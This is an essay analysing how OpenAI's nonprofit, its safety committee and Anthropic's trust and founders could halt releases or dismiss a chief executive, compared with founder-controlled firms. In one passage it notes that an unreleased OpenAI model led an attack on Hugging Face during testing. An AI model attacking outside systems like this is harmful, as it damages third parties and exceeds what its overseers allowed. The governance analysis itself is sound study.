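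The committee's power to go beyond the limits is valuable because the executives who want to release a model also run the company that writes the limits. Without that power, the committee could only check whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. The power became more important in 2026, when OpenAI developed GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and contained no safeguards for models at the highest, "critical" level of risk. OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity without having added them, though it had announced in August that it would update the framework. The committee then had no written standard for such a model, only its general authority.

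The public does not know whether a release can go ahead if the committee says nothing. The memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety, which suggests that a release needs its consent. But the memorandum also describes an authority to require changes, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the Group and in a board resolution of September 2024, and OpenAI has published neither. If silence counts as consent, an executive can get a model released by telling a busy committee too little to raise concerns.

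The extent of the committee's authority before a model's release is also unclear. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so halting its release would not have prevented the attack. The committee could perhaps have ordered the tests to stop as a "mitigation measure", but an executive could have disputed its authority to do so.

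### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence is still the testimony of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay. He testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

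Not For Private Gain calls the delays encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for them. Kolter's remark that nobody pushed back could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for short delays that executives did not much mind. A delay of several months to a model that a competitor was about to match would be a much harder test of the committee's authority.

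Kolter testified before OpenAI announced its safety measures for Astra, so his two examples almost certainly concern earlier models. In August 2026, as Astra approached the critical level, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. These were the company's announcements about its own work, and the decisions are evidence of the committee's power only if the committee asked for them or if executives acted because they expected it to. Managers who pause a model on their own initiative may deserve credit, but they are also free to restart it.

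### Nine shared directors

The Foundation's board has eleven members, and nine of them also sit on the Group's board, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. Kolter also has a right to all the information the Group's directors regularly receive, and to anything more they receive about safety.

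OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Two separate boards might well receive different information and come into conflict, and the directors in 2023 were hampered by knowing too little about the business. But the observers' seats weaken this defence, because they let Kolter and Christiano follow the Group's business without voting on it, and several more of the Foundation's directors could do the same.

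A director who sits on both boards owes her loyalty to the mission at the Foundation but has to weigh stockholders' returns at the Group. Part of her job at the Foundation is to judge what she did at the Group. If the Foundation considers replacing the Group's directors for neglecting the mission, nine of the eleven people voting will be deciding whether to remove themselves or their closest colleagues. Shared directors must take annual training on their separate duties, but the Group's chief compliance officer, an employee of the company they oversee, helps provide it. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

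OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to do so, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to the role. This wording most naturally means that someone already on both boards would leave the Group's. OpenAI instead appointed a newcomer, Christiano, on 9 September 2026. That plainly satisfies Delaware's version, which requires only two directors who are not on the Group's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign document marking the agreement's first anniversary, accepts that it satisfies California's too.

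In June 2026 the two boards shared seven of the Foundation's eight directors. OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July, and then added Christiano to the Foundation's board alone. The boards now share nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, so the proportion has fallen only from 88% to 82%. Moving an existing director instead would have reduced the number of shared directors.

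Christiano's views make him more than a token appointment. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development among the things companies can do. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and he was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took the danger.

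The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that his appointment was a public relations move, because it came during the uproar over Hugging Face and only about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI may have wanted to reassure people, but it gave a seat on the safety committee to someone who had publicly argued that its whole industry was taking too much risk. He will probably have more influence on the committee than on the full board, where he and Kolter would need the votes of four of the nine shared directors for a majority of six.

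### Whether the restructuring strengthened control

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said that OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". OpenAI claims that the structure is the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Both can cite terms that OpenAI's original proposal lacked, such as the Foundation's power to appoint directors, the mission-only rule and the committee's right to halt a release.

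Not For Private Gain agrees that the outcome is a "substantial improvement" on that proposal, but calls it a significant downgrade from the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, under which the nonprofit managed the whole enterprise. The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps and its right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. It once had authority over all business decisions, but can now only appoint and remove directors and approve a short list of major changes.

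Officials and critics therefore mostly agree on what changed, but they compare the new structure with different alternatives. The older structure is the better comparison for judging whether the mission has more protection than before, because the 2024 proposal never took effect. The Foundation has less power than under the older structure, but some of what remains is easier to enforce because OpenAI's promises are now in writing and two state governments are monitoring the company.

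If the Foundation and the Group disagree about which staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide, and the Group must supply them free of charge. The Foundation seems to have made little use of this power. The committee could presumably get a team of engineers this way, yet in September it had no known staff of its own. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation had by then hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive.

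Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit may help explain this. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, answered that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and a nonprofit can oversee safety without doing research on it, but his description of the Foundation still left out its most important job.

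The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That verdict comes from campaigners who think it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission first. The evidence on the boards' membership supports their verdict, since OpenAI added two directors who sit on both boards before it added one who is independent of the Group. The verdict is harder to justify for the committee, because it has delayed models and outsiders can't judge the work it does in private.

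### What it would take to dismiss Altman today

If several of the Foundation's directors discovered that Altman had misled the safety committee about a test result and wanted to dismiss him, the memorandum would give the Foundation no direct power to do so, because he works for the Group. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that under bylaws from October 2025, dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors. Previously, the nonprofit's board could do it by simple majority. This account comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, so it is one side's evidence, though OpenAI could easily correct a misreading of its own bylaws.

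| | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board that dismisses the chief executive | The nonprofit's, with six directors | OpenAI Group's, with nine |
| Votes needed | Four of six | Six of eight non-employee directors, on Schizer's account |
| Nonprofit's share of the business | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26% at closing, plus the warrant |
| Investors' power to remove directors | None | Up to three a year, with two-thirds of the vote |

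Three of the eight non-employee directors could therefore prevent Altman's removal. Kolter and Christiano, who owe no duty to the Group's stockholders, would have no vote.

The Foundation could get round this by changing the Group's board first. Suppose six of the Foundation's eleven directors want Altman out: Kolter, Christiano and four who sit on both boards. They would have four of the eight votes on the Group's board, and would need six. If the Foundation still acts by simple majority, the six could remove two of Altman's four supporters from the Group's board, which would give them four of the remaining six votes, the two-thirds they need. The Foundation therefore still has the legal power to remove Altman, but its directors would have to remove two colleagues from the Group's board while continuing to serve with them on the Foundation's, and Altman's allies might learn of the plan before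 the second vote.

The directors would then have to make the dismissal last, against much the same pressures as in 2023. Microsoft is one of the largest stockholders. Employees now own ordinary shares with no cap on their value, so many have more to lose from a crisis. The Foundation has more to lose too. If the dismissal cut the Group's value by a fifth, a stake worth $200 billion would shrink by $40 billion, more than the $25 billion the Foundation has pledged to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. Altman's supporters could then argue that the dismissal itself was harming the mission.

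In other ways the directors would be better placed. They could first use the committee to halt the model's release, which would remove the most urgent danger and give them time to investigate. They could show staff a specific false statement about a test. The mission-only rule would also let them tell investors that the law forbade them to consider the share price.

That last argument depends on the reason for the dismissal. A false report to the safety committee is surely a safety issue, but a general lack of candour, which was the old board's complaint, might not be. In that case, stockholders could claim that the Group's directors should have considered stockholders' losses. The business judgment rule would probably protect the directors in court, but a public dispute about their duties would not help them keep the staff. They would therefore be wise to base any dismissal on conduct that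 clearly concerns safety.

Before OpenAI settled the final terms, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the nonprofit could in theory repeat the events of 2023, but that Altman had made this "extremely unlikely" because the board was now much more tightly under his control. Transformer also described the directors as largely deferring to him. Outsiders can't easily verify these judgements, and Christiano's arrival counts slightly against them. But the voting rules alone make a dismissal harder than it was in 2023, when four people could do it in an afternoon. The Foundation can probably sustain at least a short delay, but its power to remove the chief executive seems much harder to use.

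### The postponed stock market listing

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 without settling on a date for a listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September, Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman had ruled out a listing that year because OpenAI had too much to do on safety. By late October the plans were "temporarily on ice" (NPR, 2026, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*).

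OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks the company could be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. UA.News' *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027* reports that he said this on 4 November and that OpenAI had meanwhile stepped up its private fundraising.

A stock market listing could make a dismissal easier or harder to sustain. The share price would react within minutes, and a sharp fall would strengthen calls to reverse the decision. But employees could sell shares on any trading day, rather than depending on a single private sale as they did in November 2023.

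Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would remain in force after a listing. Under the memorandum, the Group already needs the Foundation's written consent to weaken the Class N rights or to create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors. If the listing requires such consent, the Foundation could ask for concessions in return, such as more directors who serve only on its own board or a lower vote threshold for dismissing the chief executive.

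## Trust-appointed directors and founder votes: Anthropic and the founder-controlled companies

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement brought in another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The buyers got very little say over who runs the company, because a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors and the seven co-founders hold a majority of the general stockholder vote. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breached Anthropic's mission, his job would depend mainly on how the trustees and the founders used these rights.

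### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as someone's children. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim instead. Its aim is the same as the company's. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. All three helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but are not neutral.

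Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for a 2021 funding round. In 2023 it announced the final design and named five trustees, whom its board had chosen after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Before they appoint anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The chief executive, whom the trust may one day have to judge, can therefore comment on the choice of trustees but cannot veto it.

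Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that entrusting so much to five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It could easily do both, because founders who care about the mission will look for trustees who share it, and those trustees may find it hard to believe that the founders have abandoned it.

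The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The company reasoned that a young business works best with few people to satisfy, and that checks matter more once its products affect society. By September 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

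Anthropic's case for the trust is economic. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company or refuse to deal with it, but a member of the public harmed by an AI system has no contract with the company. Economists call such harm to people outside a transaction an *externality*. A public benefit corporation's directors may take externalities into account, but they answer only to stockholders, who mostly want profits. Anthropic therefore created the trust as what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that gains nothing from a higher share price. It expected the trust to leave ordinary business alone and focus on extreme risks, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders have reason to test a future model carefully instead of rushing it to market.

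This is a good argument against leaving the choice of directors entirely to investors. It is a weaker argument that the trustees will choose well, since a trustee who overlooks a dangerous decision loses no money either. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others.

### Five classes of shares

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic described the structure it would have as a listed company. It filed a revised version, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November, two days before trading began. The company has five classes of common stock.

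| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

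Founder LLC's members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair. Each founder who remains a member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority decides, so four founders can direct 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders also together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, each with one vote. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the 50.1%, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

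In its filing, Anthropic justified the founders' voting control by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Reuters, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). It also warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Dividing the vote among seven people is safer than giving it to one, because Dario Amodei needs three of his colleagues to agree with him. That protection shrinks as founders leave. If only three remained, two could direct the same 50.1%.

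International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The special votes would therefore last for about a year and a half after the number of founders fell below three.

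Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with each group's three-year terms ending in a different year. Companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at one annual meeting. That fits Anthropic's long-standing worry about AI falling into the wrong hands. But a staggered board could also limit the trust's power over its own directors, because stockholders of a Delaware company with staggered terms can normally remove a director only for cause. The trust will keep the power to remove its directors without cause only if Anthropic's certificate of incorporation makes an exception.

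### How the trust could bring about a dismissal

The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published two weeks after OpenAI's 2023 crisis, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that even with its full quota of directors, the trust "would not be able to terminate employees". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus. To have him dismissed, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with people who would do it.

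NPR and Stokel-Walker both credit the trust with four of the seven directors, which should be enough to control the board. But according to the Associated Press, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects only three directors by itself, and the stockholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, which allows for such an exception. The two accounts are compatible if the trust has four seats but needs the committee's consent for one of them.

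The nominating committee limits the trust's control of the board, so its make-up matters a great deal. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a *controlled company*, in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. According to KSL, it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee.

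If the trustees suspected that Amodei had hidden an alarming test result, their agreement with the company would let them ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose. As Morley and colleagues explain, Anthropic can refuse in some circumstances, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly disproportionate effort. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Hiding a test result would probably not trigger a notice, so the trustees would depend on their own questions or on an employee who came forward.

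If the suspicion were confirmed, dismissing Amodei would take four votes with all seven directors present. The three directors whom the trust freely chooses could not dismiss him alone, or even hold a valid meeting if the other four stayed away. The seventh director would therefore decide the matter. If that director sided with the founders, the trust would need the consent of a founder-controlled committee to install someone else. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, made the same point to the Associated Press, saying that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

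Before the listing, the trust had a simpler way to remove the chief executive, through a majority on the board, but it did not keep that majority. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan), chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would surely have had one in a vote on his own job, but a tied motion would have failed anyway. As long as he attended, the trust's directors could not have dismissed him without the vote of Razavi or his sister, unless the trustees had first filled the empty seat.

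If a vote removed Amodei as chief executive, he could still sit on the board and take part in discussions about his successor, because four founders can elect him as one of the three directors chosen by stockholders. Altman lost both his job and his board seat in November 2023 and had to organise his return from outside.

Anthropic's staff would also have more money at risk than OpenAI's had then. Its 5,300 employees own shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, according to NPR. If the share price fell 10% after a dismissal, their holdings would fall by about $23 billion. But they can now sell shares on the stock market, so they no longer depend on a single private sale that a crisis might ruin. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the founders wanted stability. She also thought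 something like OpenAI's crisis could happen there.

The trust has no legally binding measure milder than changing the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release without removing the chief executive. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's executives to defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, and Delaware law would let the board give that committee authority over releases. This would be a useful reform, because trustees who object to one release would otherwise have to threaten to change the board, which seems out of proportion to most disagreements.

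### Whether stockholders can override the trust

The trust's critics have mostly worried instead that stockholders could abolish it. Anthropic itself raised this possibility. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and the stockholders could together change the trust's powers, and so could the trustees and the directors until the trust gained its majority. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe". It argued that people rarely get an experiment of this kind right the first time, and it raised the required supermajority in stages as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues defended the failsafe as a way to protect stockholders from trustees who went astray.

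In 2024 a writer on LessWrong asked whether this made the trust powerless. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not rule out that a few large investors would be enough. The writer then obtained the company's founding document from the State of Delaware and reported on it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The document included voting thresholds for changing the trust's terms. The writer found nothing in it worse than expected and considered that slightly good news, but the main concerns remained.

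Defenders of the trust rightly objected to the word "powerless", arguing that a US president is not powerless merely because Congress can override a veto. A body whose decisions stand unless most of the owners unite against it has real influence, especially over executives who want to avoid a public fight. But the complaint about secrecy was fair. In October 2026, loops found that the certificate then in force contained no way to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still unpublished, as was a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chooses directors.

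Dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among stockholders with voting rights, according to NPR's reporting since the listing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee", for example in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests.

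Mowshowitz's reading is probably right, although it depends on how Anthropic counts the stockholders' majority. The Founder LLC share alone carries 50.1% of the *general* vote, so if it counted here, the founders could reach a majority without the employees. Both Mowshowitz and Tallarita treat the employees as necessary, which suggests that this decision has its own voting rules and that the Class E shares count in it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this: it limits Class E to "certain limited matters", without listing them. Either way, the founders would have to be unanimous. Their joint power is also cruder than the word "overrule" suggests, because ending the trust is a much bigger step than reversing one of its decisions.

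Compared with the 2023 terms, this shifts the danger from investors to founders. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, June 2026) reflects the older worry about investors. If NPR's account is complete, Wall Street cannot veto the mission by itself, because a single founder who supports the trust can block any attempt to dissolve it. Stokel-Walker also regards the structure as very hard to change. The new terms clearly better protect the mission from investors who might want to weaken it.

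The rule protects the trust least when the trust tries to remove a founder. If it tried to remove Amodei, he would be one of the seven people whose consent the override needs, and he would presumably give it. The other six include his sister and colleagues who left OpenAI with him in 2020 and have, as Reuters notes, stayed united ever since. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six is 90% likely to side with him, independently of the others. The chance that all six side with him is then 0.9^6, or about 53%. Close friends do not decide independently, so the real chance could be considerably higher. It could also be much lower if the evidence against him were strong, because a single founder could block the override by refusing consent.

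Anthropic's employees might be able to defeat the trust's decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's had no vote in November 2023 and could influence the outcome only by threatening to resign. This could make a crisis at Anthropic less destructive, because employees who can vote have less reason to resign. But the trustees would need to persuade employees whose wealth depends on the share price. Many of them probably joined because of the company's emphasis on safety, and the alliance Tallarita describes would fail if enough of them took the trust's side.

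The trustees would have the advantage at first, because a board can dismiss an executive in an afternoon, while a listed company usually needs weeks to organise a stockholder vote. But the founders could announce the same day that they intended to dissolve the trust. Staff and customers would then have reason to expect Amodei back, and a temporary successor would struggle to get anyone to follow her.

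Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while their special share lasts, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. The trust would then be supervising hired executives without a founder's votes or influence over staff, so its power to remove them could be much easier to use than it is today. Anthropic's structure may therefore work best after the founders who designed it have left.

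### What the trust has done so far

The trust does not seem to have publicly opposed Anthropic's management. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders were aligned in 2026, when Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers, for several months. He thought this alignment had helped them delay the release, but noted that they believed they were leading the field at the time. The episode is evidence that the trust can support a cautious chief executive, but it does not show how the trustees would respond to a reckless one.

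The trustees' silence is hard to interpret. Their private advice may have changed decisions without outsiders hearing about it, and an open quarrel would be a sign that such advice had failed. But they would also stay silent if they trusted the founders completely or doubted they could win a dispute with them. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it consulted the trust but did not publish the trustees' views.

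The trust's choice of directors is easier to see. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell worked in President Trump's White House. They have a great deal of experience with large organisations, which OpenAI's directors in 2023 lacked, and may be better at dismissing a chief executive if they ever decide to. None built a career in AI safety. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, welcomed his background in "law, governance, and international affairs" in a statement published by Anthropic. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, which seems a fair description of its recent appointments. This is a serious criticism only if the directors have no independent experts to explain test results to them.

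The seat left empty for more than four months is less reassuring. The trustees may have been looking for the right person or waiting for the new share structure. But Anthropic's main promise to them was a board majority, and they lacked one for most of the summer.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

At Meta, nobody can change the board to protect a mission without Mark Zuckerberg's agreement. He holds about 60% of the votes through shares with extra voting rights, according to an article carried by the brokerage Webull. Like any Delaware board, Meta's directors can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he can replace them, so a vote against him would stand only if he accepted it.

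Founder control of this kind is common in technology companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites Snap as another example. Such control can serve the public if the founder resists investors who want quick profits, which is the argument Anthropic makes for its own founders. But the founder can also resist stockholders who raise concerns about harm. For years Meta fought activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, Reuters reported. Zuckerberg's control meant he did not have to listen to those stockholders, though larger votes for them might not have prevented the harm.

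Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held roughly half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each, but a professional manager runs the company as chief executive. The board can dismiss him if the founders do not object, so in practice he is easier to remove than Meta's chief executive. However, Page and Brin would judge him as owners, and no document obliges them to put a mission first.

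Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, once tried to get its own mission board. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more independence for years afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure, including a kind used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind's leaders had sold the company before they had the structure they wanted, so they could only ask Google to give up some of its control. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, wrote the first version of their trust into an investment round when the company was new, so later investors knew what they were accepting.

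SpaceX now owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and holds shares with extra votes. Reuters contrasts Anthropic, which divides power among seven people, with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Musk's hands after its listing. xAI also shows that a legal form may do little to protect a mission when one person controls the votes. It began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported the following year.

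Anthropic is better protected against a single dominant founder than Meta or SpaceX, because Dario Amodei needs allies both to win a stockholder vote and to dissolve the trust, and the directors the trust chooses do not owe him their seats. But those allies are people he has worked with for about a decade. The table compares the legal position at each company, including OpenAI, where the nonprofit can act only by changing the board of the business.

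| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can block or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group, by six of its eight non-employee directors on Schizer's account; the OpenAI Foundation can replace those directors | Any three of the eight, unless the Foundation replaces them first |
| Anthropic | A majority of the board; the trust can freely replace three of the seven directors, and apparently a fourth if the nominating committee consents | The seventh director, by siding with the founders; all seven co-founders together with a majority of voting stockholders, by dissolving the trust |
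| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg, by replacing the directors |
| Alphabet | The board | Page and Brin, if they vote together and have enough support to replace the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board; DeepMind has no mission board of its own |
| SpaceX, including xAI | The board | Musk, as far as his extra votes let him choose the directors |

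## Who holds the board to account

The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. This protects them from investors who want faster growth, but also means nobody can vote them out for doing the job badly. A board strong enough to remove a chief executive may be wrong to do so. Directors may also have money at stake in a decision, or gradually come to see the company as its executives do, which is known as *capture*. Both companies have promised to benefit humanity, but the public can't elect their directors or sue them.

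### Independence and answerability

Directors are independent of executives if the chief executive cannot appoint, reward or remove them, and independent of investors if investors cannot do so. They are accountable to the public only if someone acting for the public can demand reasons for their decisions and replace or penalise them if those reasons are bad.

The three outside directors who helped dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 were quite independent in both senses but hardly answerable to anyone.

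Greater independence can make directors less accountable. In an ordinary company, stockholders who lose money will eventually replace a negligent board. OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately weakened that check because stockholders might also replace a board for being careful. But they did not give anyone else an equally strong power to remove bad directors.

Unlike the directors of an AI developer, unelected judges and central bankers are usually appointed by elected politicians, work within legal limits on their powers, and publish their reasons, and most people accept their authority. Directors' authority is easier to defend when they use it only to stop their own company from doing something. A private company can decline to sell a product for almost any reason, so delaying a model forces nothing on anyone, but approving a dangerous one exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. The public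 therefore has more to fear from unaccountable directors who are too permissive than from those who are too strict, although delaying a product that would have saved lives can also lead to deaths.

### What attorneys general can do

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so a state's attorney general acts for them. The attorney general can ask a court to intervene if directors use the charity's assets for another purpose or neglect their duties. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used this authority when they objected to OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. OpenAI changed the plan, which makes this the best example so far of public officials holding an AI developer's directors to a mission.

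The attorneys general had an unusually specific decision to challenge, because OpenAI had to show them its plan. An ordinary decision to release a model is much harder to challenge. An attorney general would have to prove that directors who approved a risky model had abandoned a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, and the directors could reply that they had honestly judged the benefits to be greater than the risks. Attorneys general are also politicians with many other cases, and may be reluctant to damage a large employer. Their authority over charities does not cover Anthropic's board, because Anthropic is a business.

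State attorneys general can enforce consumer law against any company. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. Such an inquiry can protect users from particular harms, but it does not examine whether the company's directors have kept to the mission.

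### What stockholders can do

Stockholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue over the directors' balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of shares if that is less. Investors valued OpenAI at around $850 billion in the spring of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. At that price, 2% is worth about $17 billion, so only a few very large investors, or a big group of smaller ones, could sue. Once a company lists its shares, a small pension fund or a rich campaigner can afford the $2 million stake. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026.

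A stockholder's lawsuit would still be difficult to win. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a long risk report, question the staff who wrote it and approve a release. A stockholder who sues because she thinks they struck the wrong balance will almost certainly lose, because their decision was informed and a reasonable person could have made it. She has a much better case if the minutes contain no discussion of the risk, or if a director stood to gain personally.

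Most people with $2 million of shares also want the price to rise. They can use the same duty against directors who give *too much* weight to the public, so a listing can hurt the mission as well as help it. OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety matters gives its board some protection from such a claim, while Anthropic's directors would have to defend the balance they struck.

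### What donors and founders can do: Musk v. Altman

Founding a charity does not by itself entitle someone to enforce its mission. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in August 2024. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that because Musk had had no direct role at OpenAI for years, his right to sue had to come from an interest in its assets, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk had given about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and its technology be open source.

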